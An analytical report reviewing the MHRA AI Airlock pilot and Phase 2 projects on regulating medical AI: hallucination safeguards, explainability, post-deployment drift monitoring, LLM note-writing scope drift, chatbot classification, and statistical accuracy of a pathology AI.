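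The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage safety measures such as RAG, and that makers retest the whole product after any adjustment in case it increases other errors. AutoMedica's prototype is good evidence for retesting. Encouraging RAG is reasonable for tools that answer from a defined set of documents, but one comparison on one product cannot show how well it works elsewhere.

The pilot did not determine how much evidence of safety is sufficient. Some participants in the MHRA workshop suggested that supervision should depend on how an LLM is used. They would not allow one to work without human oversight where errors could be severe, and would require close supervision for clinical notes and summaries. They thought administrative work, research support and patient engagement were relatively safe. The pilot did not test these categories.

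### OncoFlow: explanations and clinical performance

OncoFlow prepares information for meetings where cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment. One part of the software extracts facts such as tumour size from medical reports, and the other matches them to treatment guidelines. The regulatory question was whether making a system understandable requires sacrificing clinical performance. The hypothesis for OncoFlow was that simpler software might be easier to explain, while LLMs might perform better.

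The company used 9,000 histopathology reports, which describe tissue samples, and 3,000 radiology reports, all from breast cancer patients at Barts Health NHS Trust in London. It used 80 per cent of the reports for training, 10 per cent for testing and 10 per cent for validation. It compared software that follows hand-written rules with several LLMs, and planned to test a combination of the two.

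The rules worked for dates and numbers but could not connect information across reports written in different ways. The best LLM set-up extracted clinical information with up to 90 per cent accuracy. If that figure applies to each item, a summary with ten items would contain one error on average. For the second task, an LLM with RAG found the relevant British and European guidelines with 92 per cent accuracy and matched cancer drug protocols with 100 per cent accuracy. These two figures measure whether the software found the right guidance, not whether the treatment suited the patient. The MHRA did not state how many cases they cover.

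Some of the errors came from the medical records. When a radiology report suggested the cancer had spread but the pathology report did not confirm it, the output could be unclear. If the tumour grade was missing, the software wrote "Not Reported", which left the summary incomplete but avoided a false entry.

To explain the outputs, OncoFlow used the techniques SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the result. For data extraction, the strongest influences were whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and the tumour's HER2 status, which helps determine which drugs will work. The company also had the LLM write out the steps behind its answers. These steps can help a clinician find a mistake, but the LLM generates them like any other text, and they may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

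OncoFlow found that the LLMs clearly performed better than the rules, but it published no scores for how explainable each system was. The pilot therefore did not establish whether better performance makes a system harder to explain, or by how much.

A second report, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, covers a March 2025 workshop on explainability. It cites earlier MHRA work that called the trade-off a myth because simpler models may be just as effective. OncoFlow's rules are a counterexample, at least for extracting facts from free text, but the claim may still hold for simpler tasks, such as calculating a risk score from a few measurements.

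Participants in that workshop agreed that people need different explanations depending on their role.

| User | What they need to know | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the software went wrong and how to fix it | Technical detail on how inputs affect outputs |
| Regulator | Whether the product is safe and works as it should | An account of how the model behaves across all cases |
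| Clinician | Whether to trust a recommendation for one patient | The reasons and sources for that recommendation, and what it leaves out |
| Patient | How a decision about their health came about | A plain account, with treatment options and side effects |

They also warned that too much detail can reduce a user's confidence, while too little can lead to blind trust. They preferred a short summary that users can expand. Some doubted that SHAP and LIME would help most clinicians, because these techniques themselves need explaining. Others pointed out that a tool that reads only the medical record will miss a patient's preferences and social circumstances. The workshop also recommended that the MHRA consider a standard template for the plain-language statements in which makers explain how their products work.

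OncoFlow surveyed 16 clinicians and found that 12 considered it extremely important to understand an AI system's reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. The clinicians wanted more detail in high-risk or acute situations, when they often have the least time to read it.

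The survey measured what clinicians want, not what helps them make better decisions. A stronger test would give them some incorrect recommendations, with and without explanations, and count how many they rejected. Without such a test, the MHRA had little basis for concluding that explanations "enhanced user trust and understanding". Greater trust might not be an improvement, because an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

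The MHRA recommended that developers adapt explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. The recommendation is sensible but rests mainly on the survey and the workshop. The agency did not propose that every product be fully explainable, and noted that many devices already in use are not, including some in high-risk settings.

### Newton's Tree FAMOS: monitoring AI in hospitals

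An AI product can become less accurate after a hospital installs it, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. This is called *drift*. The company Newton's Tree developed the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a dashboard that tracks the performance of other companies' AI products while hospitals use them. Its pilot project examined whether continuous monitoring could reveal risks before they caused harm, and who should respond to them.

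FAMOS shows each type of user different data. A hospital can see every AI product it uses and examine individual cases. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product at every site, and a body such as the MHRA or NHS England would see combined trends for all products and sites. *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, an undated page in the government's collection of AI assurance techniques, adds that the service covers products only after deployment, so it cannot correct faults in their design.

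The dashboard follows three signals, and each leaves something for a person to investigate.

| Signal | What a change may indicate | What the signal cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the images or other data going in | New equipment, different patients or poor images | Whether the AI has become less accurate |
| The AI's findings over time | Drift | Whether the software or the patients' health has changed |
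| Agreement between staff and the AI | *Automation bias*, where people accept the AI's output without enough thought | Who was right |

All three signals depend on change, so if a product had missed the same type of tumour since its first day, and staff had missed it too, the trends would look normal. Finding the problem would require comparing the AI's findings with confirmed diagnoses.

Newton's Tree tested FAMOS at Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, using chest X-ray software from two companies, Qure.ai and Annalise. It planned a sample of nearly 3,000 patients. The analysis was still under way when the MHRA wrote its report, so the findings are interim. The MHRA says that 180 reports were reviewed in the testing.

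Information reached the dashboard soon after the software processed an image. The Glasgow X-rays had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. The Glasgow images also formed four distinct groups, probably because they came from four hospitals. A threshold for flagging unusual images that suits one hospital might therefore cause constant false alarms at another.

The findings on staff are harder to interpret. Four people at each site read X-rays with the AI's suggestions. Over time, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. Newton's Tree thought the rise might be a sign of automation bias in Glasgow, where all four readers were trainees and worked irregular hours, including night shifts. In Leeds, three of the four were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and everyone worked during the day.

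Because the sites differed in both experience and working hours, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Newton's Tree also acknowledged that a single reader could account for much of the trend. Rising agreement may even be a good sign, if the readers were learning when the AI was right. To identify automation bias, researchers would need to know how often the readers accepted wrong suggestions.

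The MHRA was less cautious in its summary, writing that the pilot had identified "a pattern of over-reliance" at one site and listing fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. The interim results support only a possible pattern with several possible causes. The agency also wrote that FAMOS had been used to detect drift in the AI's performance, but the published findings include no results on this.

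A separate workshop discussed what should happen after a warning. According to the MHRA, participants thought that a hospital and a manufacturer might both see a problem and each leave it to the other. They also worried that reporting every disagreement between clinicians and AI could overwhelm the official safety reporting systems. Hospitals can settle some of this when they buy a product. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* lists questions for them to ask suppliers about monitoring.

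The MHRA recommended guidance on continuous monitoring, how to set thresholds and what to do when a product crosses one. It suggested that a first threshold might trigger closer monitoring and a second might trigger intervention. The pilot showed that a dashboard can collect and display the necessary data from two health services. It did not test a threshold or show that anyone prevented harm by responding to a warning.

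### Questions for Phase 2

The MHRA published the pilot report on the day it announced the Phase 2 candidates, so applicants had written their proposals without it. But the Airlock team already knew the results, and two of the three problems it chose for Phase 2 continue the pilot's work.

The first of these is how to keep a product within its intended purpose. Participants in the MHRA workshop on hallucinations worried about answers that are correct but come from an LLM's general knowledge, outside the product's scope. Such answers are hard to spot because nothing in them is false. Participants wanted guidance to help users recognise when a tool had gone beyond its proper use.

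The other problem is how to monitor and update a device after release. FAMOS had not settled which changes should trigger action or who should take it. Phase 2 extended this problem to the updates a maker may carry out under a plan agreed in advance. The third problem is AI for in vitro diagnostics, a type of product the pilot had not included. Phase 2 had no separate problem for synthetic data or LLM judges, although the MHRA had called for more work on both.

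## Keeping an LLM product within its intended purpose

A maker can write a narrow intended purpose for its product, but an LLM can produce text on almost anything. Phase 2 explored this problem with the Class I note-writing tool TORTUS and Numan's weight-management chatbot Nu. TORTUS might start doing the work of a higher-class device, and Nu, which is not yet a medical device, might become one.

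An LLM product can go beyond its intended purpose if its maker adds features, as Numan plans to do, or if the LLM writes things that nobody asked for, which TORTUS measured.

### How TORTUS writes and checks a note

TORTUS's stated purpose is to provide administrative support by generating notes and referral letters for the patient's record, not to replace a clinician's decisions on diagnosis, prescribing, monitoring or treatment. Clinicians must review each note before saving it.

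The software transcribes the consultation. The clinician can also type into a "context box", for example to record an examination finding that nobody said aloud. A safeguard called the Context Guardrail checks this text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The LLM then drafts the note from the transcript and the typed text.

A second safeguard, the Shell, compares the draft with both sources. It removes or rewrites any statement that neither source supports, then rechecks the rewritten text. In one of TORTUS's tests, a draft stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who read that line might not consider asbestos-related lung disease.

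### Measuring scope drift

TORTUS knew of no established way to detect when a note goes beyond the product's purpose, so it designed one. It described the method in its chapter of the MHRA's case study report:

1. The software divides the note into chunks, which are short pieces of text.
2. It checks whether the transcript or the clinician's typed context supports each chunk.
3. It sends every unsupported chunk to an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, along with the full note and its sources.
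4. The judge answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the unsupported content would add or change a diagnosis, whether it would start, stop or change a medication, and whether it could affect any other clinical decision.
5. If any answer is yes, the chunk counts as drift. A note with one such chunk counts as a note with drift.

The third question is broad. In another test, the note recorded advice to seek help if the symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. The judge counted this as drift because the record would falsely show that the clinician had warned the patient.

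The judge was also instructed to assume that no clinician had reviewed the text, so the results describe what could go wrong before human review, not errors that reached patients.

### What the two safeguards changed

TORTUS compared all four combinations of the safeguards. Its statistical analysis of drift covered 580 real consultations and 100 simulated ones.

| Safeguards switched on | Real notes with drift | Average share of chunks with drift, real notes | Simulated notes with drift | Average share of chunks with drift, simulated notes |
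|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39% | 2.9% | 56% | 2.2% |
| Context Guardrail only | 30% | 2.8% | 42% | 1.7% |
| Shell only | 17% | 1.1% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Both | 20% | 1.2% | 10% | 0.3% |

In real consultations, the Shell alone cut the share of notes with drift from 39 to 17 per cent, and adding the Context Guardrail brought no further improvement. The statistical analysis, which used the share of chunks rather than notes, found a clear effect for the Shell and none for the Guardrail.

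The 30 per cent figure for the Guardrail alone, down from 39 per cent, may be a misprint. Its standard deviation is given as 0.49, which fits a rate of about 40 per cent, whereas a rate of 30 per cent would give 0.46. The share of chunks with drift also barely changed, so the Guardrail alone may have made no difference.

Both safeguards helped in the simulated consultations, because TORTUS had typed a test prompt into the context box every time. One was a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. Real clinicians typed something in only 15 per cent of consultations, and TORTUS concluded that they rarely try to misuse the box. The result is a poor reason to remove a safeguard against rare misuse, because even an effective one will seem useless in a sample with almost no misuse.

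The type of prompt made no significant difference to drift, which is odd because a prompt asking for a diagnosis should cause more drift than one mentioning the patient's vitamins. Either the request had little effect on the software's output, or the measure didn't detect the effect.

TORTUS attributed the higher rate in simulated notes to these planted prompts. That may explain why more of the simulated notes had drift, but the share of chunks with drift was higher in real consultations under every combination. The simulated notes may have been longer, with more chunks that could go wrong. With both safeguards on, as in the product's normal workflow, real notes had drift twice as often as simulated ones, so a developer that relied on the simulation would have underestimated drift.

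TORTUS also reported *precision*, the share of chunks that the sources support, for 1,745 real consultations. With both safeguards on, precision was 0.989, so about one chunk in 91 had no support. If a typical note has 30 chunks, roughly one note in three would contain an unsupported chunk, and a GP who sees 30 patients a day would have about ten to find.

### Problems with the drift measure

The measure barely separates ordinary errors from those that take the product beyond its purpose, although it is meant to. With both safeguards off, 3.0 per cent of chunks in real notes were unsupported and 2.9 per cent counted as drift. These figures come from samples of different sizes, but the gap in the simulated results was also 0.1 percentage points under every combination of safeguards. The judge seems to have treated nearly every unsupported chunk as drift. This is unsurprising, since clinicians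 use notes to make decisions and almost any false statement could affect one.

The MHRA wrote in its programme report that TORTUS had detected "out-of-scope performance" in about 39 per cent of real notes without active guardrails. These notes contained at least one unsupported statement that an LLM classified as potentially important. Such errors are not necessarily clinical decisions by the software, just as a secretary who types the wrong dose has not prescribed a drug, even though the mistake may change a patient's treatment.

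The breakdown by type supports this reading. In simulated notes with both safeguards on, the judge found diagnosis-related drift in 0.3 per cent and prescribing-related drift in 1 per cent. The "other" category accounted for 12 per cent. A breakdown for real notes would have been more useful, but TORTUS did not publish one.

The 12 per cent also conflicts with the main table, where only 10 per cent of these notes had drift of any kind. For real notes with both safeguards on, the text puts the share of chunks with drift at 1.3 per cent and the table puts it at 1.2 per cent. These discrepancies are too small to overturn the result for the Shell, but someone should have caught them before publication.

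A bigger weakness is that no person checked the LLM judge's answers. TORTUS had planned for clinicians to label a set of notes, which would have given it a standard for testing automatic measures. It used an LLM judge instead because time was short and the method could cover thousands of consultations. The chapter lists the "validation of a drift metric" among the project's outputs, but neither the main text nor the appendices compare the judge's answers with those of clinicians. A clinician did check the questions in a separate checklist for synthetic consultations, but that checklist played no part in the drift results. Philips's LLM judge had often disagreed with radiologists in the pilot, so TORTUS had good reason to test its own.

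The Shell and the drift measure may also miss the same errors. Both begin by checking the note against its sources, but TORTUS does not state whether they use the same check. If they do, the Shell removes exactly the chunks that the measure would count, and any error the check misses never appears in the results. Participants in a workshop on monitoring raised a similar concern about using one AI system to assess another, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

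The measure also doesn't count omissions, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still get a perfect score. TORTUS stopped testing for omissions when it narrowed its test plan.

TORTUS concluded that all makers of note-writing tools should consider systems for reducing hallucinations, such as its own Shell. This advice is reasonable because the Shell had a large effect in both settings, and checking notes against transcripts is an obvious way to remove unsupported text. The study provides much weaker evidence of how often a note-writing tool performs the functions of a higher-class device.

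### Numan's coach in four versions

Nu talks to adult patients about food, exercise, motivation and daily habits. Numan presents it as a wellbeing product, but it is part of a service that also includes clinicians and prescriptions, and obesity is a recognised medical condition. This makes even simple advice hard to categorise. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the February 2026 workshop on intended purpose thought a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps was normally lifestyle advice, but could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

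Numan prepared four versions of Nu for the workshop, each with its own intended purpose and examples of what it might write.

| Version | Personal data it uses | Example of its advice | Status Numan expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General wellbeing | None | Plan tomorrow's meals to make healthy routines easier | Not a device |
| 2. Lifestyle data | Weight, steps, sleep and diet | Try a wind-down routine after a short night | Not a device |
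| 3. Clinical data | Also blood tests and blood pressure, reviewed by a clinician | Move after meals, because your HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar) has risen slightly | Class I |
| 4. Memory | Also past conversations and trends over time | Do a gentle workout, because you mentioned having high blood pressure | Class IIa |

Participants broadly agreed that the early versions were easier to defend as wellbeing products. Blood results changed their view the most. A leaflet can explain what HbA1c is, but a message explaining why the reader's own result matters is much closer to medical interpretation.

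Recipes that suit a user's tastes are personalised but plainly not medical, so personalisation alone did not settle the question. Participants became more concerned when Numan combined personalisation with blood results or medical history. The patient representative argued strongly for giving Nu this information. Others pointed out that Nu might still lack the one fact that explains an unusual result, such as a condition that changes what is normal for that patient.

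Memory raised a different problem because, as the MHRA noted, the same software may support both personalised advice and something closer to monitoring, which is a medical purpose. Storing a user's preference for walking over swimming lets Nu personalise its advice, but storing symptoms and comparing months of blood results starts to resemble monitoring. The MHRA also concluded that features with a low risk individually can change a product's purpose when combined, so a company that reviews each addition separately may miss the change.

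Numan had trouble keeping to its own boundaries. In one of its examples for version 2, the user is told that more movement had coincided with more weight loss. Numan listed this kind of wording as a risk for the same version because it implies monitoring. The workout for high blood pressure in version 4 matches an item that Numan rated very high risk and planned to block.

Its expectation of Class I for version 3 is also doubtful. Numan's description allows Nu to offer "indicative" insights into conditions such as testosterone deficiency. According to the MHRA, an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a lay person, which would point to Class IIa. A clinician reviews the blood results first, but this does not obviously change the classification, because the clinician approves the data and not what Nu writes about them.

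The workshop produced opinions rather than a ruling, and participants did not identify a precise point at which Nu would become a device. Technical problems prevented Numan from demonstrating its prototype, so participants worked mainly from written descriptions. They ran out of time to discuss Aegis, the software that checks Nu's messages after they are sent. Numan had wanted to know whether using Aegis to block messages in real time would affect the product's legal status.

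### Disclaimers, low iron and iron deficiency

In the morning, when participants discussed intended purpose in general terms, they treated wording and disclaimers as useful signs of what a product was for. They listed verbs that suggest a medical purpose, including "assess", "diagnose" and "screen". Later, when they considered whole products, they paid far more attention to what the software did and how people would use it.

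A disclaimer had little influence at that point because it did not change the product. If Nu carries a disclaimer that it does not give medical advice but then explains a user's blood test, the user may still act on the explanation. For TORTUS, the MHRA called disclaimers "passive controls" because they do not stop an LLM from writing something outside its intended purpose. Users can still learn about a product's limits from them.

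The workshop's example of low iron shows why careful wording has similar limits. Nu repeats a measurement if it tells a user that their iron is low, but names a condition if it says they have iron deficiency. If the first message also recommends supplements, though, the user will probably do the same thing in either case. Tracking their iron over several tests would bring the product closer to monitoring, whichever phrase it used.

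Missing context can make either message wrong. For instance, inflammation can raise ferritin, the usual measure of iron stores, so a person who is short of iron may have a normal result. If Nu had no data on the inflammation, its message could falsely reassure that person.

Warren, writing for the Health Research Authority, similarly observed that what a system includes and emphasises can move it towards a medical purpose. The workshop's participants gave more weight to phrasing in some of their conclusions. They thought that "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because the second left the decision to the user. This rule is risky for a product like Nu, because a patient who reads that they may have a serious disease is likely to act on it, and an indicative diagnosis for a lay user may already count as a direct one.

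Participants found it more useful to look at examples of a product's output than to debate its description. They also supported Numan's idea of breaking an intended purpose into parts, such as the type of data, the user and the significance of the information. A developer can test a product by collecting realistic answers from it, including some to awkward questions, and asking what a user would do after reading them.

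Participants preferred technical limits to disclaimers, for example software that cannot produce a diagnosis or that refers high-risk questions to a professional. These limits are a commercial disadvantage, because a user whose question Nu refuses to answer can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may have no such restrictions. Participants therefore recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice, but products that are not medical devices are outside the MHRA's remit.

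### Whether unintended outputs should change a device's class

Numan chooses which features to add to Nu, so it can assess each version before release. People disagree about whether TORTUS's hallucinations, which are unintended, should affect its risk class.

Traditionally, a device's class depends on what its maker intends it to do, even if it makes errors. An inaccurate thermometer is still a thermometer. TORTUS accepted this principle in the MHRA's case study report, writing that classification follows from the intended medical purpose rather than from failures or misuse. The principle also keeps classes stable, because if the error rate decided the class, a note-writing tool could change class whenever its LLM supplier released a new model.

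Workshop participants thought a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide whether it counts as a device. TORTUS made a similar argument about classes. Although it accepted the traditional principle elsewhere in its chapter, it wrote that intended purpose alone may not be a sufficient basis for classifying tools like its own, and that drift could move its product into "Class IIa functional territory". A false diagnosis in the record can harm a patient whether or not the company intended it, and in Class I no Approved Body checks how well the company controls such errors.

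TORTUS also described a possible dividing line based on how the maker responds. Suppose a note-writing tool sometimes adds a likely diagnosis. If the maker tries to prevent this, the diagnosis is a fault that it must control. If the maker notices that doctors like the feature and leaves it in, it would struggle to argue that the diagnosis is unintended, and the product may now have a wider purpose.

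This is the most workable of the three approaches because a company's monitoring records can show what it knew and how it responded, but it does not settle how much drift a company may tolerate. TORTUS did not define a rate of drift at which a product should change class, and its measure cannot be used to set one as long as it counts almost every hallucination as drift. Most of the drift TORTUS found in simulated notes looks like faulty documentation, which is a reason to supervise these tools more closely but not to treat them as diagnostic devices.

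### Human review and clinicians' own errors

TORTUS relies on clinicians to catch the errors that its safeguards miss. Workshop participants warned of a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find few errors in an accurate system's notes, come to trust it, and stop checking the notes properly.

A better product can then leave just as many errors in the record. Suppose 3 per cent of chunks are unsupported and the clinician catches 80 per cent of them, so 0.6 per cent of chunks reach the record with an error. If the maker cuts unsupported chunks to 1.1 per cent, but the clinician reads less carefully and catches only 45 per cent of them, the share is still 0.6 per cent.

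One of the MHRA's main insights from Phase 2 was that clinicians' review of AI output can weaken over time, and it concluded that manufacturers should not treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard. The concern is plausible, but the evidence comes from workshop discussions. TORTUS did not measure how carefully clinicians read its notes or whether this changed over time. The pilot's FAMOS project had not answered the question either.

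Participants in the workshop on monitoring attributed over-reliance to the combined effect of the software, the workplace and time pressure rather than to failings of individual clinicians. They thought makers should design products that encourage real review, and suggested watching for shorter review times or less feedback from users. The MHRA reported that these signals need careful interpretation. A clinician may review a note faster because it is better written. A stronger test would put known errors into simulated notes and compare how many errors clinicians correct in their first week with the product and after six months.

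How accurate the software needs to be is also disputed. Some members of the Airlock Committee of Experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians acknowledged they could not guarantee more than 99 per cent accuracy in their own transcription. TORTUS's figure of one unsupported chunk in 91 is close to this standard, although a chunk of a note is not the same as a transcribed word.

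The MHRA favoured comparing AI with current practice in the same type of work. Otherwise, a regulator might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the job. But a suitable figure for human accuracy is hard to find. In the MHRA's case study report, NHS England warned against judging summaries by the 98 per cent accuracy often quoted for transcription. Unlike a typist, the writer of a summary has to decide what matters, and experienced clinicians often disagree about that.

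NHS England drew instead on the CREOLA study, which found fabrications in 1.47 per cent of sentences in AI-generated notes. It described this as two to four times better than the human benchmark for similar tasks, but 44 per cent of the fabrications were major errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The study also found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent, similar to that of humans, and classed about one in six omissions as major. Counting errors alone would hide these differences in severity, and participants in the Airlock preferred a standard that combined error rates and severity.

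Even then, comparing error rates leaves out who is likely to notice an error. Doctors who write their own notes were in the room and may spot a slip as they type, while those who review an AI note have to notice a plausible sentence about something that never happened. The fairest comparison, which none of the Phase 2 candidates made, would be between finished records that clinicians wrote themselves and AI notes that clinicians had reviewed.

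## Measuring the accuracy of AI that reads tissue slides

Accuracy is easier to measure for software that reads tissue slides than for clinical notes, because a hospital can check the software against a laboratory test, while a note has no single correct version. The result still depends on which slides the maker counts and how reliable the laboratory test is. UK rules for in vitro diagnostics describe what a device should achieve without specifying statistical methods or pass marks. Phase 2 explored the problem through two products. Panakeia tested its PANProfiler Colorectal on slides, while Octopath, from University College London (UCL), took part only in a workshop.

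PANProfiler examines images of bowel tumours stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the dyes used in routine diagnosis. It looks for signs of *mismatch repair deficiency*, in which tumour cells cannot correct copying errors in their DNA. Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues (2025), a group of Panakeia staff and outside researchers, report in *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* that 10 to 20 per cent of bowel cancers have the deficiency. Doctors need to know about it because these tumours often respond to immunotherapy and the patient may have Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk.

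Laboratories usually test for the deficiency by staining for four repair proteins or analysing DNA, which the MHRA says takes two to four weeks. PANProfiler takes minutes and returns "Unstable" if it finds the deficiency, "Stable" if it does not, and "Indeterminate" if it cannot determine which.

### PANProfiler's results on 2,636 slides

Panakeia tested the software on 2,636 slides from 791 patients at St James's University Hospital in Leeds. The person running it did not know the laboratory results. The company gave percentages rather than counts in its chapter of the MHRA's case study report, but the counts below reproduce all of its accuracy figures.

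| PANProfiler's answer | Laboratory found the deficiency | Laboratory did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 274 | 113 |
| Stable | 6 | 1,716 |

The other 527 slides were indeterminate. The main measures follow from these numbers.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How many slides with the deficiency did the software identify? | 274 of 280 | 97.86% |
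| Specificity | How many slides without it did the software clear? | 1,716 of 1,829 | 93.82% |
| Positive predictive value | How often was "Unstable" correct? | 274 of 387 | 70.80% |
| Negative predictive value | How often was "Stable" correct? | 1,716 of 1,722 | 99.65% |
| Test replacement rate | How often did the software give a definite answer? | 2,109 of 2,636 | 80.01% |

Nearly three in ten "Unstable" answers were wrong, even though sensitivity and specificity were both above 90 per cent. Most tumours do not have the deficiency, so a small error rate among them produces many false positives. A hospital could send every "Unstable" slide for a laboratory test before starting immunotherapy, but the software would then replace the test for 65 per cent of slides instead of 80 per cent.

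The positive predictive value also shows how Panakeia counted. It depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases that have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Panakeia gave the prevalence as 12.02 per cent, which produces a value of about 68 per cent. The 70.80 per cent it reported fits a prevalence of about 13.3 per cent, or 280 of the 2,109 slides with definite answers. The company therefore seems to have calculated accuracy per slide and left out the fifth of slides with indeterminate results.

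The patients had more than three slides each on average, and slides from one tumour resemble each other, so 280 slides provide less evidence than 280 patients would. At a rate of 12 per cent, only about 95 patients had the deficiency, and the six missed slides could have come from anywhere between one and six of them. The published confidence interval for sensitivity, 95.39 to 99.21 per cent, was calculated as if every slide were independent, so it is probably too narrow. Doctors treat patients rather than individual slides, but Panakeia gave no accuracy figures per patient. Calculating them would have required a rule for patients whose slides gave conflicting results.

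Leaving out indeterminate slides is reasonable if the laboratory tests them anyway, since the patient loses only time. But the sensitivity then applies only to slides for which the software gave a definite answer. If the 12.02 per cent refers to slides, about 317 had the deficiency and the software identified 86 per cent of them. A maker can raise the sensitivity by having the software classify more of the difficult slides as indeterminate, so a regulator needs to see the accuracy and the share of definite answers together.

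### Agreement with an imperfect test

Panakeia listed sensitivity and *positive percent agreement* as a single figure because they are calculated the same way. But calling the figure sensitivity implies that the laboratory result is correct, while agreement means only that the two tests gave the same answer. The MHRA wrote in its programme report that agreement may be the better term when the comparison test is imperfect.

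Bass and colleagues cited pooled studies in which the two laboratory methods had sensitivities of 91 and 93 per cent and specificities of 83 and 79 per cent. Some of PANProfiler's 113 false positives may therefore be laboratory errors.

Renaming the measure does not reveal which ones. A second laboratory method could settle many of the 119 disagreements, but retesting only those slides would favour the software, because it would miss errors that both tests made. A fair check would also retest a random sample of the slides on which the two tests agreed.

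Participants in the February 2026 workshop on AI diagnostics wanted makers to keep reporting sensitivity and specificity, and to add other measures if they could justify them. The MHRA's workshop report records some disagreement over whether makers or regulators should choose the extra ones. One clinician preferred a few trusted figures to a long list.

Some traditional measures need adapting. PANProfiler does not measure the amount of a substance, so its maker cannot trace its results back to a calibration sample as it could for a blood test. Participants suggested substitutes such as the minimum amount of tumour the software needs for a reliable result.

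### Variation between hospitals, stains and scanners

The Airlock results came from one hospital. Bass and colleagues had already tested PANProfiler on slides from Leeds, Wales and Northern Ireland, and added Scottish slides that the company had used in development.

| Source of slides | Slides | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 3,124 | 92.45% | 94.28% | 88.35% |
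| Northern Ireland | 398 | 91.67% | 93.75% | 71.36% |
| Wales | 54 | 100% | 80.00% | 94.44% |
| Scotland | 1,125 | 97.41% | 84.44% | 65.2% |

The Welsh figures are very uncertain because only 11 slides had the deficiency. Elsewhere, the largest difference is in how often the AI gave a definite answer. A hospital that expected to avoid 88 per cent of its laboratory tests, the Leeds figure, might avoid only 65 to 71 per cent.

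Staining and scanning could account for some of this. Laboratories use different reagents and timings, which can make the same tissue look darker or pinker, and scanners differ in colour, resolution and focus. A pathologist can usually allow for these differences, but they change the pixel values that the software analyses. PANProfiler standardises colours first, which helps with shade but cannot restore detail in a blurred image. Bass and colleagues suggested that poor tissue processing, staining or scanning might explain part of the indeterminate results, but their study cannot separate these causes from differences between patients.

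The study's design probably also made the software look more accurate than it would be in routine use. The researchers excluded 1,234 of the 4,810 images they had collected. Some showed tissue the product is not meant for, but others had folds, air bubbles or blurred areas, which also occur in routine work. Bass and colleagues set separate decision thresholds for Leeds and Northern Ireland, using local slides with known results. A new hospital might need to do the same before it could expect similar accuracy.

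Most of their samples came from surgery, but biopsies are more common in routine practice and contain less tissue. *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer* (2022) covered similar software, whose score for separating positive from negative tumours reached 0.96 on surgical samples but was 0.89 on biopsies. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

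The Leeds figure for sensitivity rose from 92.45 per cent in the earlier study to 97.86 per cent in the Airlock, while the share of definite answers fell from 88 to 80 per cent. Stricter thresholds could have caused both changes, but Panakeia did not explain them. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *PANProfiler Colorectal* page advertises 94 per cent sensitivity and 92 per cent specificity. A buyer would need to know which version, slides and thresholds each figure is based on.

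UCL proposed a "System Verification Protocol", a set of checks a hospital could use to confirm that Octopath works with its own stains and scanners. Workshop participants could not settle who would be liable if a hospital skipped the checks, changed its stain and got worse results. The UK National External Quality Assessment Service already runs a scheme that checks digital slides for faults, and participants heard that the scheme had found images that did not accurately show what was on the glass.

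### Comparing PANProfiler 1.0 with 1.1

Panakeia also compared version 1.0, from 2024, with version 1.1, from 2025, for which it had tightened its data quality checks and optimised the model. The counts below are again reconstructed from its percentages.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answers | 53.54% (295 of 551) | 80.55% (439 of 545) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 95.59% (87.64–99.08) | 96.00% (88.75–99.17) |
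| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 92.07% (87.76–95.23) | 95.33% (92.63–97.26) |
| Negative predictive value, as printed | 95.58% | 99.14% |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 20 |

Each version missed three slides with the deficiency, and their confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap almost completely, so the comparison provides no evidence that sensitivity improved. Version 1.1 did clearly improve in giving 144 more definite answers while making one fewer error in total.

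The negative predictive value for version 1.0 must be a mistake, because it lies outside its confidence interval of 95.84 to 99.53 per cent. The counts give 98.58 per cent, so someone probably mistyped a digit. With that correction, the improvement is about half a percentage point instead of three and a half.

Panakeia may have tested its software on slides already used to tune it, which would be a more serious problem. Bass and colleagues used 551 Leeds slides to choose the software's thresholds, and Panakeia tested version 1.0 on 551 Leeds slides that may be the same ones.

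Panakeia used the update to ask what counts as a significant change. It pointed out that the intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class had stayed the same. Workshop participants thought such a change might not be significant if performance remained within preset limits, but that one that altered clinical outcomes was likely to be significant.

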